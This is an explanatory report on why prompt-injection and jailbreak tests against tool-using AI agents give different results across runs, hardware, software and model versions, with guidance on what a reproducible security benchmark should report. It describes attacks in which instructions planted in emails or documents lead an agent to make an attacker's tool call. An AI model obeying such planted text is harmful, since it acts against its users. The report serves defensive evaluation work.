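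They also traced where runs diverge. In one case, two runs of Qwen3 32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Because each tool result goes back into the prompt, a trivial difference in wording can change the outcome more easily for an agent than for a chatbot.

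The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of all 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Attack tests are usually much smaller. If attack outcomes varied as much between runs as these coding outcomes, a test with 43 scenarios would have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

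Results on a single task vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in web applications, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents one machine-learning task and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

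A few studies have repeated actual attacks on agents. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) used a language model as a con artist that tried to manipulate other agents. Over three repetitions, the standard deviation of the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points. Qwen3 8B, the only small local model in the comparison, had the largest standard deviation and a mean ASR of 53.3%. But the published figures are consistent with only ten or six tasks per condition, so a single changed outcome would move the rate by 10 or 17 points. The results therefore show that such small tests are unstable, but not that Qwen3 8B is especially erratic.

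*Divide and Inject* (2026) ran two automated attack searches with three seeds each, on four models and 81 cases. Although the attack success rate varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 5.8 points, the same method had the higher average on all four models.

Rahman and Kim ran the same test on GPT-4o twice at temperature 0.7, with 160 trials per run, and counted 51 successes in one run and 64 in the other. The success rates, 31.9% and 40.0%, differ by about 8 percentage points, not the roughly 13 points they report, which is the difference in the number of successes. If all the trials had the same chance of success, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. However, the trials used eight fixed web pages, and in the run with 64 successes, five of the pages either always worked or never did. Only the other three could add much random variation, and on that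 basis a gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in a hundred. The provider may have changed something between the runs, which a confidence interval for a single run would not reveal.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

The same input often gives different outputs even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. This happens because computers round numbers after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions.

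Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the order of addition can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next bfloat16 value after 1 is about 1.0078, so a result between the two is rounded to the nearer one. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

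A language model adds up thousands of products for every value it computes. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the type of GPU, on how many GPUs share the model, and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. Moving an agent from a rented server to a home computer may change all three.

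Like the rounding errors from quantisation, the resulting differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a single GPU and varying the other requests in the batch. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This noise can therefore affect whether a model follows a planted instruction when it is undecided, but has almost no effect when the model is sure of its next step.

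*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often near-ties occur. At about 1% of 2.6 million positions, the probabilities of the top two tokens were within about 10% of each other. Moving to a different type of GPU typically changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%. Flips are therefore rare for any one token, but replies contain many tokens, so the formula for repeated attempts applies again. If one token in 500 flipped, a reply of 200 tokens would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.998^200) of changing somewhere, and a reply of 2,000 tokens would have a 98% chance.

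### Twelve configurations of the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs, and with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 configurations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

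| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is almost three problems and 1.92 is less than one. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviations in bfloat16 were between 0.83 and 1.59 points. The reasoning models vary more on AIME'24 partly because they write far more text, and the choice of token can flip at each step. A 32-bit format rounds so finely that the variation almost disappears, and it stayed below 0.4 points on the larger tests too.

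Random sampling can give a more repeatable score than greedy decoding if researchers average enough runs. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation across six configurations was 1.72 points for the average of 16 sampled runs and 0.37 points for the average of 64. The score from a single greedy run depends on how one machine resolves a few near-ties between tokens.

Computing in 32 bits takes twice as much memory and time as computing in bfloat16. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 32 GB for its weights, which rules out most home computers. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than 32 bits throughout, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations.

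### Identical results on different GPUs

LayerCast makes the errors small, but the order of the additions still depends on the GPU. ReproFuse, software by Cooper and colleagues, splits each sum based only on the size of the calculation, so every GPU performs the same additions in the same order.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three generations of Nvidia GPU (A100, L40S and H100). On four benchmarks, they measured the share of problems for which at least two of the GPUs produced different text under greedy decoding. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, this share was 31% to 100%, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast it was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other combination, the output for one problem differed by one token, but the final answer was the same.

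That remaining token came from the attention step, in which the model weighs earlier parts of the text against each other. ReproFuse doesn't control this step. It covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and those layers' outputs matched bit for bit on all three GPUs.

ReproFuse loses speed by doing this. It can't use tensor cores, the fast units that GPUs have for this kind of arithmetic, because their rounding differs from one generation to the next. It also can't tune its calculations to the machine it runs on. Even so, it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits. It helps a home user match a published run only if the original researchers used it too.

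Runs that produce different text can also have the same outcome. Most of the problems that diverged under ordinary arithmetic probably still got the same mark, since two solutions can differ in wording and reach the same answer. Likewise, an agent can phrase its reply to Marta differently and still add the cactus.

### Software settings that look like hardware noise

Two machines can also give different results because they run different software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same uncompressed models on the same GPU with six programs, using greedy decoding and a batch size of one. The largest gap was on school mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama.

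Much of this gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Switching the penalty off raised the model's score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. The penalty might matter even more for an agent, which has to copy names and addresses exactly to make a working tool call, but nobody has tested this.

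Pape and colleagues also tried jailbreak prompts and found that the same reasoning model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points depending on the program that ran it. They didn't separate the effect of default settings from that of arithmetic in this test, so a person who got a different jailbreak rate on another machine would have to compare settings before attributing the difference to the GPU.

Results can be very stable within one program on one machine. With Ollama, none of the five models' scores on the mathematics, science and coding tests changed across 12 runs. Someone who repeats an attack on a home computer with greedy decoding, one request at a time, may therefore get the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one in the original paper.

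Cooper and colleagues found that the chat template for Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt. The date change alone created differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts on which they otherwise matched perfectly.

### Attacks at temperature zero

Most of these studies measured accuracy, and a model could give unstable answers in mathematics but respond consistently to planted instructions. Several experiments come close, but nobody seems to have published a test that attacks a tool-using agent at temperature zero and changes only the GPU or the batch size.

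Chouldechova and colleagues repeated jailbreak attempts 49 times with a setting that should be identical to greedy decoding. Each prompt should therefore have always succeeded or always failed, but some succeeded only part of the time. The researchers suspect that splitting the model across several GPUs caused this. An attack's success can thus vary even when the software makes no random choice.

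In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how often safety verdicts change when only the batch changes. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters received the same harmful requests at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring suggested that about 0.5% of the verdicts changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed replies and found a real change in behaviour in only 17, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, also scored automatically, the rate ranged from zero to 2.4%.

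Kadadekar then reran 55 suspicious cases on one H100. Under the standard version of vLLM, 22 verdicts changed with the batch. None did under a version whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, so rounding was evidently the cause in those 22 cases.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) is the closest test of small local agents. Three quantised models with 7 to 11 billion parameters answered questions in Polish by calling weather tools, at temperature zero. The benchmark contained pairs of tasks that had identical prompts and differed only in how the harness scored them. Each pair should therefore have produced the same output, but only 100 of 180 did. In some of the others, one run omitted the markup that a tool call needs, which would be enough to make an attack fail.

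Prejzner also later repeated 80 runs with a different graphics driver, and all 80 came out exactly the same. The differences within pairs may therefore depend on a prompt's position in the sequence of tasks rather than on chance. One possible reason is prefix caching, where the software reuses its work on the beginning of an earlier prompt. Pape and colleagues found that this changes the order of additions and that llama.cpp and Ollama do it by default. If that is the cause, running only one scenario from a benchmark could give a different result for that scenario than running them all in order.

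On this evidence, changing the hardware should usually move an agent's average ASR by a few points at most, because flips happen in both directions and partly cancel out. Agents in reasoning mode are likely to vary more, since they write more tokens. A drop from 60% to zero is far too large to come from rounding, and a scoring error, a missing payload or a different template is a much more likely cause.

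With greedy decoding, a single attack can work every time on the server used in a paper and never on a home computer running the same weights, if the model was almost equally likely to make the attacker's tool call or not. Repeating the run at home won't reveal this near-tie, but the token probabilities at that point will. If the token that begins the call has a probability of 48%, the attack nearly worked, but if it has a probability of 0.1%, rounding did not cause the failure.

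## What a reproducible security benchmark should report

Anyone who repeats an attack and gets a different result has to find out which of many possible causes is responsible. That requires a record of the model file, the settings and the events of each run, but published papers often lack even a record of the model file.

### What 72 papers left out

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6%) didn't identify their model precisely, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. Another nine had the problem in part of their work. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine common pitfalls, with two reading each paper.

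In 34 papers (47.2%), the authors extended their findings to models they hadn't tested, often larger and more capable ones. This problem affected all of the work in 14 of these papers and part of it in 19, and in one it was only likely. Such judgements are partly subjective. Across all nine pitfalls, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

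Evertz and colleagues also measured how much a missing version number can matter. OpenAI has offered several dated versions, or snapshots, of a model under one name. The team attacked ten of them with the same secret-keeping test that it used on quantised models, making about 1,000 attempts per snapshot:

| Model name | Attack success rate (ASR) of each snapshot |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023), 16.11% (January 2024) |
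| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023), 8.05% (June 2023) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023), 2.13% (January 2024), 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024), 0.10% (August 2024), 0.20% (November 2024) |

The later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked its secret about three and a half times as often as the earlier one, a gap too large to be chance. The differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are within sampling error, although Evertz and colleagues describe the differences for the other models as notable. These models are now old, so the rates are only of historical interest. But if a paper named its model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a reader couldn't tell whether to expect a leak rate of 4.63% or 16.11%.

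The team ran into this problem when it re-implemented a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper identified its model only as GPT-4. One GPT-4 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report a model's exact version, how they accessed it and the date. For open-weight models, they also recommend naming the repository and specific revision. Researchers should describe the prompt format, quantisation level, decoding settings and any processing of the output, and report how often inputs exceed the context limit. If a language model judges the results, people should check a meaningful sample of its verdicts.

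These recommendations cover quantisation, templates and truncated prompts well, but they omit repeated runs, the hardware, and evidence that a planted instruction reached the agent. The last omission is probably because the survey wasn't specifically about agents.

### What security conferences check

Security conferences use artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines the code, data and other materials behind a paper. USENIX, which runs one of the leading conferences, made part of this evaluation a condition of acceptance in 2026. Authors had to put their materials in permanent storage, which excludes GitHub, or convince the reviewers that they couldn't share them. The committee then confirmed that everything the authors had promised was there.

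Two further checks, of whether the materials work and whether they reproduce the paper's results, were optional. For these checks, USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* require an appendix that describes the hardware, software and configuration and explains how to reproduce each major claim. At least two committee members review each submission.

Other conferences have different rules. In 2026, IEEE S&P strongly encouraged authors to share their materials, and ACM CCS required an appendix listing everything readers need to evaluate a paper's main contributions.

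The availability check, which USENIX made compulsory, is also the easiest to pass. secartifacts' *Results*, a list for the 2026 NDSS conference, covers 114 sets of materials. The committee found 112 available and 97 functional, and it reproduced the results of 70. The other 44 didn't necessarily fail, since some authors may not have asked for the reproduction check. According to secartifacts' 2024 description of the badges, materials don't have to work, be correct or have documentation to earn the availability badge.

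A successful reproduction can confirm a wrong number. If a committee had run the faulty harness that Shaw audited on llama3.1:8b, it would probably have obtained something close to the reported 62.8% and awarded its highest badge. Artifact evaluation is good at finding missing files and undocumented settings, but it is much less likely to find a scoring error, because the committee uses the authors' scoring.

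### Official guidance and checklists

The US government's main contribution is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline that CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026. The guideline covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so no official body checks whether a benchmark follows it.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) counts nine practices in the draft and praises its treatment of agents, which includes the software around the model, limits on tokens, time and cost, and the conditions for stopping a run. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of a token limit, 500,000 weighted tokens per agent. Such limits matter in attack tests because a poisoned document can't hijack an agent that runs out of tokens before opening it.

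Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports much of the draft. The draft includes guidance on statistical uncertainty, common bugs and reporting results for individual test items, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment mainly recommends that the draft address reliability throughout, including whether an agent gets the same result every time, instead of treating it as an optional extra. It also objects that the draft presents the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

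Their own study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. It also showed that errors in a benchmark can affect some measures more than others. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures, because confidence in a correct answer no longer looked like overconfidence.

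The draft concentrates on measuring what models can do, so it doesn't cover a distinction that attack tests need, between a model that resists an attack and one that is unable to carry it out. Capability tests don't need this distinction because they measure ability. Someone could follow good practice for capability tests and still publish a security ranking with the least capable models at the top.

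*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance published in July 2026 by nine countries and the European Union, excludes adversarial testing and agents from its scope, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score different models by the same criteria, but they may prompt the models differently if the aim is to find out what each can do. In an attack test comparing local agents, every model should therefore face the same success condition, but each needs its own chat template and parser. Forcing one template on all the models would handicap most of them.

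*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's ISED, is broader. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty of the result and any conflict of interest. The last item is relevant to companies that sell a defence and also publish the benchmark it does well on. Like the international guidance, the post doesn't mention quantisation or hardware, and nobody enforces it.

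The Agentic Benchmark Checklist comes closest to covering the errors Shaw found. ddkang explains in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the checklist has two criteria for a valid benchmark. First, an agent should be able to complete a task only by using the ability the task is meant to test, so it mustn't be able to pass by overwriting the test files. Second, the scoring should record a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

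A harness that counts any use of the calendar tool as a hijack fails the second criterion. Developers can apply both criteria to their own benchmarks without waiting for a conference. But neither criterion would reveal that two people used different 4-bit files, or that one of them got an unlucky set of random draws.

### AgentDojo-Inspect

A benchmark can also change after publication. AgentDojo-Inspect, a separate copy of AgentDojo's code from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), is a good example of how others can maintain one. The institute made four changes:

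- It connected AgentDojo to Inspect, a widely used program for running AI tests.
- It fixed bugs in the tasks and removed some tasks of low quality.
- It added attacks in the workspace environment that steal large amounts of data.
- It added an environment with a command line, to test whether an attacker can make the agent run a malicious program.

According to CAISI, this took its staff several days. The original developers have since adopted most of the bug fixes and the new workspace attacks, so people who don't use the government's copy benefit too. The new attacks probably account for some of the increase in AgentDojo's workspace attacks from 6 to 14.

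The drawback is that "AgentDojo" no longer refers to one test, so users need to state which version of the code they ran. Maintainers can also help by running one unchanged model on the old and new versions and publishing both results, which shows how much of a later change in results comes from the benchmark.

The position paper *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* argues that the field needs more shared, maintained software. Artifact evaluation confirms individual claims but doesn't provide such software. AgentDojo-Inspect partly fills that need, although its official record describes its updates as irregular.

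### A minimum report

None of these standards covers every cause of a failed reproduction. A minimum report would include, for each cause, the information that someone repeating the experiment needs to recognise it or rule it out.

Suppose Jonas, who sings in Marta's choir, tests an email and calendar agent on his home computer. It runs on an invented model called Heron 8B. He pairs 10 user tasks with 4 attacker's goals and runs each of the 40 pairs five times. His report could look like this:

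| Item | Cause it helps to identify | Jonas's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | different weights or quantisation | Q4_K_M file with SHA-256 fingerprint 3b7e…; publisher, download date and llama.cpp release used for quantising; compiler settings not disclosed |
| Template and parser | wrong markup, unreadable tool calls, truncated prompts | template stored in the file; llama.cpp's parser for this model family; limit of 32,768 tokens, longest prompt 11,400 |
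| Runtime and hardware | hidden defaults, rounding | release number of the program; one 16 GB graphics card and its driver version; one request at a time; prefix caching off |
| Decoding settings and limits | random sampling, runs that end early | temperature 0.7; seeds 1 to 5; no repetition penalty; reasoning off; at most 15 model calls per run |
| Attack and success condition | text tuned to another model, scoring errors | texts written by hand and tried beforehand only on another 8B model; version of the harness; success means an executed call with the attacker's arguments |
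| Proof of delivery | missing or unread payload | planted in 200 of 200 runs, present in the prompt in 184 |
| Tool-use check | inability | the four attacker's goals as ordinary requests, 10 runs each: completed 10, 9, 8 and 0 times |
| Benign utility | an agent that can't do its job | 36 of 50 runs without an attack (72%) |
| Attempts and intervals | chance | 18 of 200 attempts succeeded (9%, 95% interval about 1% to 17%); 6 of 40 pairs succeeded at least once, 2 every time |
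| Full traces | errors that nobody has thought of yet | 290 logs with every prompt, unparsed reply, tool call and result |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, so two people can confirm that they have the same model without exchanging several gigabytes. Liu and Tsai note that a quantised file also includes the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, so the fingerprint covers these too. The program that runs the model may use a different template, so Jonas records which one it used.

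The fingerprint doesn't help anyone rebuild a file that has disappeared. Jonas can't supply the build details either, because publishers rarely disclose them and the GGUF format has no field for them. He should keep a copy of the file if the licence allows it.

In the tool-use check, Heron 8B never completed the fourth goal even when its user asked, so the 50 attacks with that goal don't show that it resists attacks. Excluding them raises the attack success rate from 9% (18 of 200) to 12% (18 of 150).

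The interval is wide because five attempts at the same pair tend to have similar outcomes. Jonas therefore calculates it from the 40 averages, one for each pair. Treating all 200 attempts as independent would give a narrower interval of 6% to 14%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since his pairs share only four goals.

Now suppose Priya repeats the test and none of her 200 attacks succeeds. Her model file has the same fingerprint and her agent completes short tasks normally, but the planted text was in the prompt in only 9 runs. She finds that her program limits the context to 4,096 tokens, which cuts off most of the poisoned messages. Without the entry on delivery, she might have concluded that Heron 8B resists the attack.

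Jonas doesn't have to write all of this by hand, since a harness can record most of it. The manifest Shaw describes is a good start, but it doesn't list the graphics card, the chat template or the quantisation. Adding them would make it much more useful for local models.

If somebody can't report everything on the list, the evidence favours starting with proof of delivery, the tool-use check and the traces. Errors in delivery and scoring turned 0 of 43 into 62.8%, while changing the hardware usually seems to move an average by a few points at most.

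### Published attacks can be misused or trained on

A complete report includes the attack texts, which anyone could then copy. ISED therefore advises evaluators to omit from public reports anything in their metrics, methods and test sets that could help an attacker. They should still describe how they created and checked the data. Taken literally, this advice would remove much of the minimum report, since full traces contain the attacks word for word.

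A staged release avoids most of this conflict. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the affected model, who may need the full details to fix it. USENIX similarly lets authors put sensitive materials in permanent storage that readers have to request access to, but requires them to publish everything else. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the agency will receive data on participants' attack strategies from Gray Swan AI's public competition. The public set contains only 95 attacks.

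Jonas could publish all his traces with each attack text replaced by a number and a fingerprint. Readers would still see that text 17 was in the prompt, which call the model made next and whether the call met the success condition. They could also apply a different success condition. Anyone who later got access to the texts could use the fingerprints to confirm they were the originals. Before publishing, he would have to check the model's replies for attack text, because a model sometimes quotes what it has read.

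This doesn't help someone at home who isn't regarded as a trusted body. Jonas could publish a few plainly worded attacks with harmless goals, such as adding a cactus to a calendar, for such people to use. They could then test delivery, the template, the parser and the tool calls, though they couldn't reproduce his success rate. A carefully tuned text isn't safe to publish just because its goal is harmless, since an attacker could keep the wording and replace the goal. There is little reason to withhold texts that have been public for years, such as AgentDojo's standard attack.

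Published tests can also end up in training data. A model trained on AgentDojo's attacks might ignore those texts and still follow new ones. DCOD reports that the draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help evaluators find out whether a model has seen a test. The strings can reveal the problem but don't prevent it. ISED adds that developers can use a published test to generate similar training data, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of their tests to reduce the risk substantially.

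The withheld part also serves as a control. If a model's ASR were 9% on Jonas's published attacks and 30% on similar attacks he had kept private, training on the published ones would be a likely explanation.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme in which organisations can volunteer their models for testing on data that developers don't see, starting with a small number of tasks. This protects the tests well, but outsiders can't repeat them and have to trust the scoring. Shaw found the faults in one benchmark only by comparing its source code with its data, so secrecy can leave such faults undetected. Publishing the scoring code and a sample of retired tests would reduce that risk.

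### Hosted models disappear

Once a company withdraws a hosted model, readers can't rerun an attack on it, even with a perfect report. USENIX scheduled the optional checks for papers in its first 2026 cycle between late January and mid-March. If a company withdrew a model in April, the committee could have reproduced a result that no later reader can test.

Stored traces are the best substitute. They let people examine what the model did and score it again, which is how Shaw compared two scoring rules on the same 258 attack runs. According to NIST, CAISI built an AI tool that searches transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. NIST says that reading every transcript by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It encourages evaluators to explain how they reviewed their transcripts when they publish results.

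Traces can't show what a model would have done with different input. Shaw corrected the scoring using the stored runs, but testing the undelivered payloads required new runs because the model had never read them. If the model had been withdrawn by then, nobody could have found out how it would respond to them.

Researchers can prepare for this by running the same attacks on an open-weight model and publishing the fingerprint of its file. Years later, somebody can run that file in their own setup. If they get the original result, their harness probably works, and a different result on a newer hosted model is more likely to come from that model. But using the open-weight model's success rate as an estimate for the withdrawn model would repeat the mistake that Evertz and colleagues found in almost half of the papers they reviewed.

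### Repeated runs cost money

Most of the minimum report takes little effort, since recording a fingerprint, a version number or a temperature takes seconds and traces need only storage. Repeated attempts take the most time and money. If each of Jonas's 290 runs takes a minute, he needs about five hours and some electricity. Running AgentDojo's 949 pairs five times each on an expensive hosted model would mean paying for 4,745 runs.

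The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing how many test items and attempts to use. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

Part of the answer depends on what the extra runs are for. Suppose a test has n pairs with m attempts at each. If B is the variance of the true success rate between pairs, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same pair, the variance of the measured average is

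B/n + W/(nm)

With a fixed budget of nm runs, the second term stays the same, while the first gets smaller as the number of pairs increases. New pairs therefore improve the estimate more than repeated attempts do. Jonas's 200 attempts on 40 pairs have a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. If he had tried 200 different pairs once each and found the same rate, it would have been about 2.0 points. (Writing the additional pairs would take him time, and the formula assumes that they are independent.)

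Repeated attempts are still necessary to find out whether the same attacks succeed every time and how much an attacker gains by trying again. The researchers at Princeton University are right to insist on them for those purposes, but not every pair needs five attempts. A tester with a limited budget could run all 949 AgentDojo pairs once, then run 40 randomly chosen pairs four more times each. That would take 1,109 runs, less than a quarter of the number needed to run every pair five times, and would provide an average and an estimate of its stability.

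Saving the traces also reduces later costs, because correcting a scoring error then doesn't require new runs.
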